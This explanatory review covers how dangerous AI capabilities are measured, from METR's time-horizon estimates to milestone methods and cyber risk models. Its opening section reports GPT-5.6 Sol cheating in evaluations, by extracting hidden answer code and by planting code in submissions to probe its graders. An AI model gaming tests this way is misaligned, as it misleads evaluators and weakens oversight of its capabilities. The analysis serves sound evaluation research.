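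### Cheating and the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 this review changed an estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR (2026) was evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR has paid skilled people to do the work and averaged the times of those who succeeded. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and a model usually finishes them several times faster than a person.

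A curve of this kind has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 8 hours and b at 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 2-hour task and a 20% chance on a 32-hour task.

To locate h, testers need some tasks that the model mostly completes and some that it mostly fails, and they are running out of the second kind. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

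With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR also had to decide what counted as success. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, to get a better score. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

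| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each method makes a different assumption about what would have happened if the model had not cheated. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would never have completed those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it always would have. The model's honest ability should lie between these two estimates, apart from sampling error. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

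The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a 24-fold difference equals almost a year and a half of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

The best way to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the capability the threshold covers. Extracting the answer is no evidence that a model can do honest engineering work, but finding and exploiting a flaw in the test environment may be evidence of offensive cyber skills, and an assessor who records it only as a failure loses that evidence. METR thinks that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

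METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones in software and research. The conclusion also depends on the premise that those existing models could not fully automate AI research.

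The scoring problem did not affect the verdict, because METR took the time horizon out of the argument. The verdict now depends more on the other premises. If the model also cheated on the benchmarks that OpenAI reported, its scores are probably too high, which would not weaken the claim that it is not far ahead. Poor elicitation on those benchmarks would weaken the claim, because it would make the scores too low. The trend is weaker support, since an assessor who expects each model to follow it will be slow to recognise one that departs from it.

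Seven months earlier, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on earlier models and could support that judgment with its own measurement, a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes). For GPT-5.6 Sol, readers have to trust evidence that came largely from the developer. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication. METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result, and that nobody should treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

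### Faulty tasks

Sometimes the task itself is broken, even though the model behaves properly and the grader works as designed. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) collects examples from published cybersecurity tests and other evaluations. In one, a model asked to extract hidden text from a file wrote out a command and its correct output without running the command, so it had evidently seen the solution in training. In another, a model asked to reproduce the contents of a file deleted the file, gave an empty answer and received a nearly perfect score.

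Both faults make a model look more capable than it is. All-or-nothing scoring can make it look less capable, because a model that gets 90% of a procedure right but fails at the last step scores zero. That may be fair if the threat is a model acting alone, but it is misleading if the threat is a person who could finish the last step. In that case, partial scores for milestones, the checkpoints inside a task, would be more useful. A task that nobody can complete, because a file is missing or the instructions are ambiguous, also lowers the score.

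Faults are common even in carefully built tests. When METR (2026) revised its time-horizon suite in January, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated another 53, which together make up 40% of the suite. *METR Time Horizons* describes the removed tasks as flawed. Of the 53 updates, 40 changed the task's definition and 26 changed the estimate of how long a person needs to complete it; 13 did both. An update doesn't prove that the old version gave wrong results, so 40% is best read as an upper limit on the share of faulty tasks that METR found.

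A wrong time estimate affects the verdict even when every run is graded correctly. If a task is estimated to take a person ten hours but actually takes two, a model that completes it gets too much credit. METR thinks its estimates are probably too long for professionals, because the people it hired did not know the projects beforehand. A two-hour task in the suite is closer to what a new employee could do in two hours.

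The way testers look for faults can introduce bias. Under METR's protocol, someone reads every run that falls short of full marks to find out whether a fault in the task, scoring or software was responsible. Testers who did only this would correct the errors that make a model look weak and leave the ones that make it look strong. Reviewing only suspicious successes would have the opposite effect, which would suit a developer that wants to claim its model lacks a dangerous capability.

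### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is different because its errors go almost entirely in one direction: they make the model look less capable than it is.

A test can greatly understate a model's capability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give the example of GPT-4 Turbo on CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. In the original evaluation, the model exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Repeating the original test a thousand times would still have produced a narrow interval around 5%.

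No formula can derive the 71% from the 5%, so testers have to argue that little improvement remains possible. As a practical standard, METR's protocol suggests asking whether another team could rapidly and predictably improve the results. Before the real test, testers use a separate set of practice tasks to adjust the prompts and tools, and sometimes to train the model further. METR also recommends a computing budget of at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. If a developer's team can't achieve much more in a month, METR considers this moderately good evidence that others would need a large effort to do so, though the team may have missed a simple trick.

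Barnett and Thiergart go further, arguing that evaluations cannot establish upper limits on what a model can do, since nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation was good enough. For misuse, they accept a narrower aim, which is for testers to be better than attackers at bringing out dangerous capabilities. Testers can gain an advantage by working with versions of the model that attackers cannot get, though they lose it if someone steals the model. That aim is not enough for a model that pursues its own ends, because the model might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

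Weak elicitation leads directly to a false "not reached" verdict, and the same poor setup can lower the scores on every test in an assessment.

### Tasks unlike the real activity

A test can measure something easier or harder than the real activity even when it runs perfectly. METR describes its own tasks as much "cleaner" than real work because they are self-contained, have clear goals and allow automatic scoring. It has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole.

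Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses METR's own list of differences between its task suite and real work to argue that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI could replace large numbers of workers. In the suite, models don't have to deal with other agents, and they seldom have to conserve a scarce resource or face serious consequences for a mistake. These differences are good reasons to doubt that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of a professional's work, but much weaker reasons to ignore a low score. A model that cannot complete the clean version of a task after serious elicitation is unlikely to complete a messier one.

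METR has since added more open-ended tasks, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, the update found continued exponential progress in some areas and weaker results on tasks that require judgement. One task required models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. An assessor with only the coding results could easily have overestimated how close the models were to automating AI research.

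An artificial setting can also make a model look weaker than it is. Gekker and colleagues point out that some testers cut off internet access for safety, although a real attacker would have it. An attacker may also have colleagues, specialised tools and time to try again. Assessors therefore have to compare the test with the scenario in the threshold to tell whether the result overstates or understates the model's capability. A pass is weak evidence for "reached" if the test is easier than the scenario, and a failure is weak evidence for "not reached" if the test is harder.

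### Passed and failed tests as evidence

A failed test is usually weaker evidence of inability than a passed test is of capability, because a capable model can fail through bad luck, poor elicitation or a broken task.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The assessor initially thinks the model is as likely to have the capability as to lack it, and then sees one test result.

| Testing conditions | Chance that a capable model passes | Chance that an incapable model passes | Probability of capability after a pass | Probability of capability after a fail |
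|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test, weak elicitation | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Sound test, strong elicitation | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.05 |
| Cheating possible, weak elicitation | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

With weak elicitation, a model that passes is almost certainly capable, but a model that fails still has a 29% chance of being capable. Better elicitation makes a fail much stronger evidence that the model is not capable, and hardly changes the strength of the evidence from a pass. Cheating mainly weakens the evidence from a pass.

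Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of testing that places all dangers on a single scale. They estimate how dangerous an AI system is by the highest level at which any test detects a capability. Tests above the system's true level never detect a capability, and tests below it may miss one, so the estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

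How far it falls short depends on the sensitivity of the tests, r, which can vary along the scale. If the true level is y, the probability that the estimate is no higher than some lower level x is

exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from x to y.

When r is constant, this is e^(−r(y − x)). If r is 0.5, for example, the chance that testers detect nothing in the five units just below the true level is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. When the system is well above the bottom of the scale, the estimate's bias, meaning its average shortfall from the true level, is about 1/r, or two units in this example.

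The same shortfall also delays warnings. Bova and colleagues imagine systems that gain one unit of danger per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. If sensitivity is constant but fairly low, testers have just under a 10% chance of never noticing that a system has crossed the threshold. When they do notice, they are on average 1.5 steps late. Quadrupling the sensitivity cuts the average delay to 0.5 steps.

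The results are much worse if the tests run out at higher levels. When sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, the less sensitive programme has a 40% chance of missing the crossing. If the threshold lies above the level where sensitivity falls, the chance of missing it can exceed 80%, even for the programme with better tests at lower levels. METR faced a version of this problem when models began to solve its longest tasks, although in that case the shortage of hard tasks meant the estimate could be too high or too low.

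These numbers are illustrative, and the conclusion that the estimate can only be too low follows from the assumption that tests produce no false positives. Bova and colleagues make this assumption to keep the analysis tractable, and acknowledge that real tests may produce false positives. The runs in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated would be false positives if testers mistook them for honest work.

A verdict based on the highest pass is especially vulnerable to false passes. If a model takes ten tests that it cannot legitimately complete, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false pass, it has a 40% chance of passing at least one. METR's protocol averages success rates within each level of difficulty instead of relying on the maximum, partly so that one memorised task cannot decide the score. But averaging can hide a single real and dangerous success among many failures. An assessor who wants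 to use the highest pass as a lower bound has to read that run closely enough to know that the model completed the task legitimately.

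## Can the chance of completing a whole task be computed from its steps?

A long task gives a model many chances to fail, so even a dangerous model may rarely complete it. Assessors need to know how often it succeeds, because an attacker may want only one success. They can run the whole task many times and count the successes, or they can measure the success rate of each step separately and calculate the chance of completing the whole task.

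Counting successes is simple but expensive when success is rare. If a model completes a task once in 1,000 runs on average, testers who make only 100 runs have a 90% chance of seeing no success. To estimate the rate with a standard error of a tenth of its true value, they need about 100,000 runs. At a hypothetical $10 a run, that would cost $1 million for one task and one model.

### Two ways to avoid counting

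Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two cheaper alternatives to counting successes directly in *Evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities* (2024). Later that year, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues checked both methods against direct counts in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*.

In the milestone method, testers divide a task into milestones that the model has to pass in a fixed order. They start the model at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, measure how often it passes, and multiply the rates:

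P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂, given M₁) × … × P(Mₙ, given Mₙ₋₁)

Phuong and colleagues started each later milestone from a human-written solution, while Højmark and colleagues started it from one of the model's own successful runs up to that point.

If the model never passes some milestone, the product is zero or close to it, and testers learn little. For this case Phuong and colleagues proposed expert best-of-N. Whenever the model has to act, it generates N possible actions, and testers rank them from most to least probable by the model's own reckoning. A human expert then picks the first one that looks like progress. Picking action number i counts as giving the model log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of information. Converted back into a probability, that is 1/(i(i + 1)), so for k picks

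P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × … × 1/(iₖ(iₖ + 1))

If an expert picks the first action, then the third, then the first again, the expert has supplied about 5.6 bits of information, and the estimated chance of completing the whole task is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/2, or about 2%.

### Why milestones need fewer runs

Suppose a task has three milestones and the model passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the task once in 1,000 runs. In 100 end-to-end runs, about ten reach the second milestone and one reaches the third. Testers get plenty of evidence about the first milestone and almost none about the third. With the milestone method, they make 100 attempts at each milestone. This takes more work, because most end-to-end runs would have stopped early, but precision increases by much more than the work does.

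Højmark and colleagues proved that the gain is general. Variance measures how much an estimate would scatter if testers repeated the whole exercise. Divided by the square of the true rate p, the variance from N end-to-end runs is

(1/p − 1) ÷ N

and the variance from N attempts at each milestone is approximately

[(1/p₁ − 1) + (1/p₂ − 1) + … + (1/pₙ − 1)] ÷ N

With 100 attempts in the example, the first expression is 999/100 and the second is 27/100, so the second gives a standard error about six times smaller. The second can never exceed the first, because 1/p is the product of all the 1/pᵢ, and multiplying out that product gives 1, plus the sum in the square brackets, plus further terms that are never negative.

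All of this holds only if p really is the product of the milestone rates.

### Ten tasks, counted and calculated

To test this, Højmark and colleagues ran ten tasks, mostly with GPT-4o but with the weaker GPT-3.5 on the easier ones. They describe the tasks as drawn mainly from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, although they label only four that way in their task list. The tasks have two to eight milestones and involve running code, working in a terminal and solving puzzles. The team chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the milestone method. They ran each task end to end 100 times and made 100 attempts at each milestone.

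They graded the end-to-end runs twice. Under the strict grading, a run succeeded only if the model submitted the right value at every milestone, in order, as well as the right final answer. Under the other, only the final answer counted. For expert best-of-N they made three runs per task, with 16 proposed actions at each step. All figures are percentages:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Its 97.5% upper limit | Counted, every milestone compulsory | Counted, final answer only | Expert best-of-N estimate |
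|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Debugging | 36.4 | 45.2 | 30 | 40 | 5.0 |
| Marathon pace | 17.6 | 23.2 | 20 | 25 | 0.0 |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6 | 75.3 | 72 | 76 | 13.8 |
| Secret Santa | 31.7 | 39.8 | 38 | 48 | 1.7 |
| Scavenger hunt | 39.2 | 47.7 | 46 | 79 | 0.4 |
| Food sales | 76.9 | 84.4 | 73 | 95 | 5.5 |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8 | 32.8 | 27 | 29 | 1.7 |
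| Freon volume | 55.6 | 64.9 | 58 | 91 | 0.2 |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2 | 96.6 | 96 | 96 | 0.4 |

The milestone method did well when every milestone was compulsory. Only one task, the agent script, had a counted rate outside the interval around its estimate. That rate came from a single success in 100 runs, which is compatible with a true rate between 0.03% and 5.4%.

When runs were scored only on the final answer, seven of the ten counted rates lay above the interval. A few of the seven were close. On the Collatz task, the counted rate was less than one percentage point above the interval, and a count of 76 in 100 has a standard error of about four points. But the milestone estimate was lower than the counted rate on all ten tasks, which would happen about once in a thousand times if errors were equally likely in either direction. On the scavenger hunt, food sales and freon tasks, the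 gap was between 18 and 40 points.

In the scavenger hunt, 79 of 100 runs ended with the right answer, but only 46 passed every milestone. The other 33 successful runs skipped a milestone, reached it in a different order, or got past it without submitting the expected value, none of which would matter to an attacker. Testers who multiply milestone rates are estimating the chance of success by one prescribed route, which is lower than the overall chance of success whenever another route exists.

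Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method to subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate the chance of rare failures. To estimate how often a river rises five metres, an engineer can multiply the chance that it reaches one metre by the chance that it then reaches two, and so on up to five. This avoids the milestone method's bias because water cannot reach five metres without passing four. But a programmer can complete the steps of fixing a large codebase in many orders, so a tester who prescribes one order leaves out the other ways to succeed.

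Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were below the counted rate on all ten tasks and below the milestone estimate on nine. Its estimate for the doubling task was 0.4%, though GPT-3.5 completes that task 96% of the time. The team left out failed expert runs, which would have counted as zero and, if anything, lowered the averages in the table further.

The cause is that the expert's first pick at each step multiplies the estimate by 1/2, even if all 16 proposed actions would work. Twenty trivial steps would therefore reduce the estimate for a near-certain success to about one in a million. Højmark and colleagues show that no table for converting bits to success rates could correct this. An easy task with enough trivial steps uses as many bits as a hard one, so the same number of bits would correspond to two very different success rates.

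These results date from 2024 and come from testing models that are now old on tasks that were not dangerous. Stronger models may find more routes that the testers did not list, which would make the bias worse, but nobody has shown this by repeating the experiment on current models.

### When the product is too high

Multiplying the success rates of steps can also overestimate the chance of completing the whole task. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether AI agents use only the permissions they need. The model must first choose a skill, then use it within bounds, but the second stage always starts with the correct skill already chosen. The product of the two rates was below 15% for each of the ten models. The paper calls that figure an optimistic upper bound, because a model that had just chosen badly would start the second stage from a worse position.

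A starting point prepared by a person may be easier to continue from than the model's own clumsier work, or harder if the model would have set things up in a way that suited it. Human-written starting points also lose information about which cases the model finds easy. In the earlier example with 100 targets, testers who prepared every starting point would measure a 50% pass rate at step 2, not the 75% that belongs in the product.

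Multiplying the steps' probabilities can give the wrong chance of completing the whole task even when each probability is correct. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) proves this with an example in which two steps depend on the same coin flip. Each step succeeds half the time, so an assessor who gives each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying gives 0.25. But the model completes the task half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

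Milestone results can still show where a model fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes security tests in which Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to use information from earlier in a task, mostly because it had never obtained the information. An assessor looking only at final scores would have wrongly concluded that the model was bad at reusing information, and might have expected that weakness to stop an attacker who could supply the information himself.

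### Estimators that do not fix the route

Højmark and colleagues recommended that evaluators borrow techniques from the older study of rare events, including weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have since applied it to text in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They have a model write many responses at once, each starting with an equal share of the total probability. At intervals they pause and sort the unfinished responses into groups that seem about equally likely to end in the rare outcome. They copy responses in the thinly populated groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the shares so that each group keeps its total. To estimate the outcome's probability, they add up the shares of the responses that reached it.

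The groups serve as milestones, but no response has to pass through any particular group. The estimate is therefore right on average even if the researchers sort badly, though bad sorting makes it less precise. In one test on a small story-writing model, the rare outcome occurred about once in 80,000 responses. The method needed about half as many samples as direct counting when it used a good measure of progress, but more than five times as many when the sorting was random. With random sorting, 91% of the trials produced an estimate of zero.

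Other researchers have adapted related techniques. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which also works towards a rare event through intermediate levels. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws samples from an altered source that produces the event more often, then weights each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered source. Expert best-of-N is a crude form of importance sampling with the wrong weights. Even with the right weights, the estimate can vary widely if the altered source rarely produces some kind of failure that the original model does produce, because the few samples of that kind get very large weights.

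Liu and colleagues tested their method on single written responses, not on agents that work through a task with tools. To use it on an agent, testers would have to copy the whole computer environment at every pause, and would need a way to recognize progress even when the agent takes an approach they had not thought of. For now, milestones are the practical option for long tasks, so it matters how an error in one of them affects the result.

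### A chain of five steps

In an invented task with five steps, a model passes the steps at rates of 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, each measured starting from a completed earlier step. The product of these rates is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.1512, or about 0.15.

Suppose weak elicitation has made each of the five rates 10% too low. Their product is then 0.9⁵, or 0.59, times its true value, so the testers report 0.09 instead of 0.15. With 20 steps, the same error would leave only 12% of the true value. Errors that differ from step to step partly cancel, but weak elicitation usually lowers all the rates together.

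If the rate for any one step is 20% too high, the product is also 20% too high. But a change of the same number of percentage points affects the product more at a hard step than at an easy one. Raising the rate at step 3 from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the product to 0.18, while raising the rate at step 5 from 0.9 to 1 lifts it only to 0.17. Testers with time for a few extra runs do best to use them on the steps with the lowest rates.

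Then suppose somebody notices a second, independent way through step 3 that works 40% of the time. As in the earlier three-step project, the step's rate rises from 0.5 to 0.7, which lifts the product to 0.21. A single overlooked route has changed the answer by 40%, although every measured rate was correct. (If the routes are not independent, the product could lie anywhere from 0.15, where the second way works only when the first does, to 0.27, where it works only when the first does not.)

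### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who fails can often try again. If attempts at the original chain are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty is 1 − (1 − 0.1512)²⁰, or 96%. With the underestimated figure of 0.09, it would still be 85%. Retries make the verdict less sensitive to errors in the steps when the success rate is this high. When the rate is very low, the chance of at least one success is roughly the rate times the number of attempts, so an error in the rate changes that chance by almost the same proportion.

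Attempts are rarely independent, however. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) treats every task as having its own success probability for a given agent, so that an average pass rate can hide a wide spread. An average of 15% over many targets is compatible with all of these:

| How the model does on individual targets | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts on one target |
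|---|---|
| About 15% on every target | 96% |
| About 30% on half of them, never on the rest | 50% |
| Always on 15% of them, never on the rest | 15% |

METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on some tasks of a given length and always failed on others, which suggests that real models lie somewhere between the top row and the bottom one. For a fixed average success rate, more variation between targets always makes retries on one target less useful. Variation helps the attacker within a single run, though, because a mix of easy and hard targets makes the chance of succeeding at all five steps higher than the product of the average rates. An attacker who moves on to a new target after each failure gets closer to the 96%, since the new target may be an easy one.

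Attempts can also affect one another. A failure may alert the defender or teach the attacker what to do differently. The number of attempts needed also depends heavily on whether the attacker has to start again from the beginning. In the five-step chain, an attacker who returns to step 1 after each failure needs about 19 attempts at individual steps, on average, to finish, compared with between seven and eight for one who keeps their progress.

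The difference grows when success is rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a result from Phuong and colleagues. On the four-milestone task "Implement paper", Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues estimated the chance that a model completes one full run at below 1 in 2,700. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues instead asked how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of any success might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

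A model that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time has a 2.5% chance of failing forty times in a row, so forty straight failures cannot rule out that rate. At that rate, it would pass four milestones in a row about once in 16,600 runs. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, the forty failures are good evidence, because the attacker could make 166 complete runs before exceeding a 1% chance of finishing the task. If the attacker keeps every milestone passed, the failures are weak evidence, because four successes anywhere in the sequence are enough and the same 1% limit allows only ten attempts at individual milestones.

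Even the figure of ten assumes that no other route exists and that the model's chance at each milestone never exceeds the tested rate, whatever has happened before. The test record cannot confirm either assumption. Suppose one hidden fact, such as whether the target runs a familiar system, decides every attempt and is favourable in 10% of cases. Tests on fresh cases then show a 10% success rate at each milestone. But an attacker who meets a favourable case passes every milestone at the first try, so the chance of completing two milestones in two attempts is 10%, not the 1% given by multiplying the two rates.

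### Cost per success

If retries are cheap, the success rate alone is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with a model. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes also reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. Irregular reports that on one of its cryptography challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On a network challenge, the same model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

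The model appears stronger on the network challenge when judged by success rate, but solving that challenge costs more than four times as much as solving the other. Irregular argues that an assessor should treat both as practically solved, since many attackers can afford $1,000.

The successful runs on the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average, because they end when the model reaches the goal, while failed runs continue to the limit of 1,000 steps. The $965 figure therefore depends partly on the limit the testers chose, and an attacker who gave up on failing runs sooner might pay much less.

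Cost per success is also less sensitive to the errors described above than a threshold on the success rate is. If each run cost $50, the five-step chain would cost about $330 per success. If testers' estimate of every step's success rate were a tenth too low, they would report $560. That difference would hardly matter to an attacker with a budget of thousands of dollars, but the same error would lower the chain's estimated success rate from about 15% to 9%, putting it below a 10% threshold.

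Cost per success suits attackers who can try many targets, or the same one repeatedly, without consequences. If one failed attempt would alert the only target a spy service cares about, the chance of success in the first few attempts matters more. Because prices change, Irregular suggests publishing the number of tokens, the units of text that developers charge for, alongside the dollars. If a model never succeeds, there is no cost per success to report. Testers can still publish what they spent, since giving up after $2 is a very different result from giving up after $10,000.

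### Two warnings about multiplying

Experts have to estimate the probability of any step that nobody has measured. In 2016 the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against multiplying such estimates at all. He used the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing stages that must all occur, assigning each a probability, and multiplying these to get a very small number. His best-known example, retold in the Alignment Forum's entry on the *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and arrived at 2%. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's estimates implied at most a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while the probability implied by prediction markets was 75%.

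*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's account of three mistakes behind such results. People estimate the probability of a later stage as it looks today, when they should estimate it assuming that all the earlier stages have already happened. They treat stages as compulsory when other routes exist. They also avoid extreme probabilities, so a longer list always produces a smaller answer. If twenty stages each have a true chance of 0.99, the chance of completing them all is 0.82, but an expert who never goes above 0.9 will get at most 0.12.

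Experiments on judgement have found the opposite error. Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 (reproduced by Farnam Street) that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. When Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave people more experience of the separate events, their estimates followed the true probabilities more closely but remained too high. Memory aids that saved people from having to remember the separate probabilities did reduce the error. The researchers attribute the error to people taking something like a weighted average of the probabilities. For the five-step chain, the plain average is 0.70 and the product is 0.15.

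The two warnings apply to different ways of reaching an estimate. An expert who watches a model do fairly well at every step and then judges the whole plan by feel is likely to rate its chances too high, and would do better to write down the steps and multiply. Yudkowsky's mistakes are a risk for an expert who has already written down fifteen steps and put 70% on each. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, thought that Yudkowsky's point might help explain the experimental error. In ordinary life, getting through five stages is often a good reason to expect to get through the sixth, so a person who doesn't multiply may be following a habit that usually works but fails with ten separate locks.

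Measuring success rates prevents only some of the mistakes Yudkowsky describes. Starting each milestone from the model's own earlier success avoids the first. Højmark and colleagues found the second in their ten tasks, where the product of the measured rates was still too low. Expert best-of-N builds in the third, because its formula cannot give any step a probability above 50%.

Yudkowsky went too far in concluding that nobody should use the method. He had cited jefftk's estimate of the prospects for reviving frozen bodies as an especially bad example. jefftk replied that his figures were conditional and that he saw no other route worth counting. He also pointed out that businesses routinely multiply stage by stage to predict how many visitors will become customers, and do better than by guessing the total. These businesses can measure each stage and compare the prediction with actual sales,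 which assessors of rare and dangerous tasks can seldom do.

Listing alternative routes carries a similar risk of making the overall estimate too high, as described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*. If ten independent routes each have a 2% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 18%. An expert who gives each route 10%, because anything lower feels too small, will estimate 65%.

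An assessor can test for these faults by dividing the task differently. If the numbers are right, splitting one step into two leaves the product unchanged, because the two new rates multiply to the old one. If the experts' estimate for the whole task drops from 0.15 to 0.05 when they get a more detailed list of steps, the length of the list is affecting the answer. Software can have the same fault. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) examined systems that multiply an agent's confidence at each step to predict whether its run will fail. On one benchmark of simulated household tasks, stand-in values that contained no information about the agent's confidence predicted failure about as well as the real ones, and usually slightly better, so the product there mostly measured how many steps the agent had taken.

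## How do quantitative risk models combine the steps?

The calculations so far give only the chance that an attack succeeds. The harm also depends on how many people try, how often they try, and how much damage each success does. A quantitative risk model includes all of these and produces a figure such as the expected damage per year, which a developer or regulator can compare with the damage it is willing to accept.

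SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published two papers on quantitative risk modelling in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method with six steps. The modeller chooses scenarios, breaks each into factors, and estimates every factor for a world without AI. The modeller then picks benchmarks that indicate how capable an AI model is, asks experts how each factor would change at different levels of capability, and combines the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

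### From attack steps to annual damage

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. One has hobbyists sending deceptive emails, another has skilled criminals holding a small company's data to ransom, and a third has a leading state's hackers spying. For each scenario the team calculates

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

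Because the factors multiply, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the total. These figures are invented:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 130 | 1.3 | 26% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 | 1.2 | 18% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 | 47% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 | 9% |
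| **Expected annual damage** | **$20 million** | **$54.9 million** | **2.7** | **100%** |

No factor rises by more than 60%, but the expected damage nearly triples. Murray and colleagues calculate each factor's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes. For multiplied factors, this simplifies to taking the logarithm of each ratio, since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Each share in the last column is one factor's logarithm divided by the sum of all four.

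The chance of success has a task chain of its own. The team takes its steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 objectives, and keeps only those where failure would ruin the attack. Where it divides an objective into several techniques, it joins them with one of three gates, which are rules for combining chances. For two independent techniques with a 40% and a 30% chance of working, the gates give:

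| Gate | Meaning | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Both must work | 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | 0.4 + 0.3 − 0.12 = 58% |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | 40% if the attacker picks the better one, 35% if they pick at random |

The baseline estimates come from incident reports, government agencies and security companies. The data are sparse because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. The team's best estimate for one step of the ransomware scenario was 50%, with a range from 20% to 90%, and the team warned that the source material was weak.

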